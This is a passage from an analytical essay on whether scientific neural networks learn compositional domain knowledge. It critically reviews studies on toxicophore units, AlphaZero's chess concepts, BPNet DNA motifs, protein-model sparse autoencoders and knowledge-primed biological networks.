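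Preuer and colleagues compared every hidden unit with about 650 known toxicophores. For about 290 of them, at least one unit's activation differed significantly between molecules with and without the toxicophore. Most of these toxicophores first appeared in the early layers, and those that first appeared later tended to contain more atoms. The researchers conclude that the network constructs larger substructures in its higher layers.

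The test is weak evidence for the textbook hierarchy, although the result resembles it. Preuer and colleagues describe four hidden layers of 1,024 units, which gives about 2.7 million unit-toxicophore pairs. (An eighth layer also appears in their chart, so it's unclear how many layers they compared.) Correcting for that many comparisons strictly limits chance results, but a significant difference can still be small. If 2,000 of the 12,000 molecules contained some toxicophore, a unit would pass the test even if a molecule with the toxicophore activated it more than one without it only about 54% of the time. Such a unit would be far from a toxicophore detector.

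Rare toxicophores need a much stronger signal to pass the test. One that occurs in only 20 molecules would need a figure of roughly 86%. Larger toxicophores are probably rarer, so they would pass in fewer layers. The first layer where they pass would then tend to be later, even if the network did not build them there. Preuer and colleagues also didn't check how many of these correlations an untrained network would produce, and they didn't change any unit to see what happened downstream.

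Their second network gave better evidence of domain knowledge. It starts from individual atoms, and each of its three convolutional layers adds information from neighbouring atoms. The researchers trained it on 4,337 compounds to predict which ones cause mutations. They then skipped the step that merges all the atoms and fed each atom's activations separately into the rest of the network to score that atom's surroundings. The highest-scoring structures included azides, epoxides and aromatic nitro groups, which chemists already knew to cause mutations.

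Here the network's scores determined which structures to examine, and the comparison with the literature came afterwards. But the match is at the last convolutional layer, and later layers cover larger parts of the molecule by design. The match therefore provides little evidence about whether the network recognises an epoxide by combining simpler chemical features.

The nuclear study and the search for toxicophore units both started with a list of known concepts, so they could find only concepts on that list. Some of their matches may also reflect chance or a related concept, as with volume and surface. Advance predictions and retraining help here as they do elsewhere. With scientific networks, researchers can also test a prediction outside the network.

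### Chess concepts over twenty blocks

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, while a separate search procedure looks ahead. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained linear probes for chess concepts on each of the network's 20 blocks, at many stages of its training. They took many of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program that evaluates positions with handwritten rules, and added 116 of their own.

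By AlphaZero's tenth block, a probe could explain more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall score. The same probe did very badly early in training, so the network's design doesn't explain the result. The researchers also trained probes on the board position and on random numbers, to check that the probes weren't computing the concepts themselves. A second training run produced very similar results, so these concepts are a fairly stable feature of what AlphaZero learns.

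Different concepts followed different paths through the network:

- Whether the opponent threatens checkmate became easier to read throughout the network.
- Stockfish's overall measure of threats was easiest to read in an early block and much harder to read later.
- Some concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, were never easy to read.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that concepts which peak early are intermediate results that later blocks use and then discard. We would expect this if the network composes concepts, but the later blocks may instead keep the same information in a form that a linear probe can't read. Some of the gradual build-up also comes from the network's design. A convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring squares, so the network needs several blocks to work out a bishop's move across the board, whatever it has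 learned.

The researchers acknowledge that their probes show correlation, not causation. They considered changing the activations for one concept and observing others in later blocks, which would test whether the network builds later concepts from earlier ones. But they warned that this might put the network into a state that never occurs in play. Chess concepts are also hard to separate. If a queen is shielding its own king from attack, removing the queen to change "the queen can be captured" also puts the king in check. The study therefore follows concepts across layers without showing that the network builds one from another.

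McGrath and colleagues also checked AlphaZero's learning from outside the network. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the study, looked at games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he saw the other results. He judged that the version after 16,000 training steps had only a crude grasp of piece values, that the version after 32,000 had a solid one, and that the main improvement by 64,000 was in king safety. The team had separately measured which concepts best predicted the network's estimate of who was winning. Piece values began to matter for that prediction at about 16,000 steps, and king safety only from about 32,000. Kramnik's judgments match the measurements well on the order in which the concepts were learned during training, but this is not evidence of their order across layers.

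### Concepts taught to grandmasters

Probes for known concepts can't reveal whether AlphaZero knows anything that people don't. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, therefore started from AlphaZero's own choices. For a given position, they compared the sequence of moves its search preferred with inferior alternatives. They then looked for a direction v in a layer's activations such that

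v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred sequence and z⁻ for those along an inferior one. Among the directions that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, in order to leave out anything irrelevant.

The method was first tested on known strategic themes. Adding a theme's direction to the activations helped AlphaZero's network solve puzzles on that theme, so the network uses at least some of these directions.

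The researchers then filtered the new concepts. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves and trained it on example positions paired with the full program's moves. The concept counted as teachable if the earlier version then did better on new positions of the same kind. In the examples they present, it improved more than when it learned from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest because they were no easier to describe using AlphaZero's games than using human ones, which left less than 2% of the original concepts.

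Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on some of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42%, and from 38% to 44%. If each stage had the same number of puzzles, together they solved 13 of 52 before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 after.

This is a demanding test of whether the concepts have meaning outside the network, because the grandmasters had to apply them to positions they hadn't seen. One concept was to make small preparatory moves that restrict the opponent and help only much later. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward.

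The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style in general. The puzzles in the second test may also have been easier, and Schut and colleagues mention that puzzle difficulty may have varied. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, which is usually a very good move but not always the only one.

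The new concepts that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero came mainly from block 19 and from a layer close to the choice of move. They drew a graph that connects these concepts to familiar ones, such as space and king safety, but the connections depend partly on how often the concepts occur together, so the graph doesn't show that AlphaZero computes the new concepts from the familiar ones. The study is good evidence that a network can have knowledge that experts lack, but that evidence comes from single layers.

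### DNA patterns tested in living cells

Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA and help switch genes on or off. Each tends to bind to certain short sequences, called motifs. BPNet, a convolutional network, predicts where along a stretch of DNA a transcription factor binds and how strongly. *Tangermeme* calls these outputs the shape and strength of the binding. The network receives only the DNA letters, without a list of motifs.

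Avsec and colleagues introduced BPNet in 2021 in *Base-resolution models of transcription-factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*. They trained it to predict the binding of four transcription factors in mouse stem cells, calculated how much each DNA letter contributed to the predictions, and grouped similar stretches with high contributions into motifs. To study how motifs work together, they inserted pairs of motifs into random DNA, varied the distance between them, and measured how the predicted binding changed. Harsanyi's formula measures the same kind of interaction.

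The network predicted that one of the proteins, Nanog, binds best when motifs are spaced by multiples of about 10.5 letters. One turn of the DNA helix is about that long, so motifs spaced this way end up on the same side. The network also predicted that some motifs affect each other's binding mostly one way. For instance, a motif for the protein Sox2 should help Nanog bind, while a Nanog motif should do little for Sox2. The researchers then edited individual motifs in living cells and measured the binding again, and the results agreed with the one-way effect.

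This is the best evidence of domain knowledge among these cases, because the experiment could easily have contradicted the prediction. But it confirms only the whole network's prediction. As with the two lamp networks, we can't tell from correct outputs whether BPNet detects whole motifs and then combines them, or responds to many overlapping fragments of both motifs.

Other researchers have since used BPNet and similar networks on a larger scale, and their results still need external checks. *JASPAR 2026*, the latest version of a database of motifs, includes motifs from BPNet models for 240 human transcription factors. Its curators kept a motif only if laboratory measurements outside living cells supported it. In a cell, proteins often bind together, so a model of one protein can learn the motif of another. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence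 model* gives the example of YAP1, which attaches to DNA through a second protein, TEAD4. The curators' rule protects against such mistakes, but it could also exclude a real motif that appears only in living cells.

A clear motif doesn't always identify the protein that binds it, because related proteins have very similar motifs. *Synergistic and antagonistic activities of IRF8 and FOS enhancer pairs* reports that its assignments still need experimental confirmation for this reason. The learned motifs also depend on the task. *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* compares a network that predicts binding with one that predicts DNA accessibility. The binding network found the expected motifs for all five proteins, while the accessibility network missed Nanog's.

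Retraining can show which findings are stable. *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution* compares two networks that predict DNA accessibility in 90 types of immune cell. The researchers selected 1,082 sequences that the newer network predicted well, and better than the older one, in five training runs from different starting points. In these sequences, 23 groups of motifs contributed significantly more often to the newer network's predictions than to the older one's. So if one network doesn't use a motif, that is weak evidence that the motif doesn't matter in the cell.

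In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on individual layers of ESM-2, a language model that learns from protein sequences by filling in hidden amino acids. They compared the resulting features with labels in a protein database, such as binding sites and structural motifs. Many features matched a label, far more than single units did, and some could help fill in labels missing from the database. As in language models trained on text, the features depend partly on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. Because the matches are within individual layers, they don't show how the model builds a binding-site feature from simpler ones.

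### Networks whose units have names from the start

Researchers can assign meanings to a network's units before training instead of searching for them afterward. In *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, Fortelny and Bock (2020) built networks in which each unit represents a gene or protein. Two units are connected only if public databases list a possible regulatory relationship between them. The network predicts a cell's state from the activity of its genes, and the researchers interpret the learned weights as estimates of each protein's importance.

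They contrast this with ordinary networks, in which hidden units have no biological counterpart and very different networks can predict equally well. The second problem doesn't disappear when the units have names. Suppose two proteins, P and Q, receive the same signal s and both act on the same gene. The network's output is

ps + qs

where p and q are the weights for the two proteins. If the data require a total weight of 1, then p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 fit exactly as well as p = 0.1 and q = 0.9. One training run would suggest that P is important, and the next that Q is. In an ordinary network this would hardly matter, because nobody would have a name for either unit. Here it could send biologists after the wrong protein.

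Fortelny and Bock use a training method designed to make the weights easier to interpret. But a result can stay the same each time a network is retrained and still be wrong. For example, a penalty on the squares of the weights would favour p = q = 0.5 in every run, even if only P acts on the gene in real cells. Retraining therefore can't replace an experiment.

Composition also means something different in these networks, because the structure of named parts is set before training begins. Each unit computes its value from units that stand for other proteins. As Kieval's argument about design suggests, this gives scientists some reason to trust the result, but it can't show that the network learned the structure during training. A unit also won't necessarily behave like the protein it is named after. If the databases lack an important connection, training may use another unit to compensate,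 and that unit's value would no longer follow its own protein's activity.

Biologists could test whether a unit represents a protein by blocking the protein in real cells and setting the unit to zero in the network. If it does, the change the network predicts should match the change measured in the cells. They could also measure the activity of proteins further along the pathway and compare it with the values of the later units. Agreement at each step would be evidence that the units represent the right things and that the network combines them in the right order, which none of the other studies has shown.
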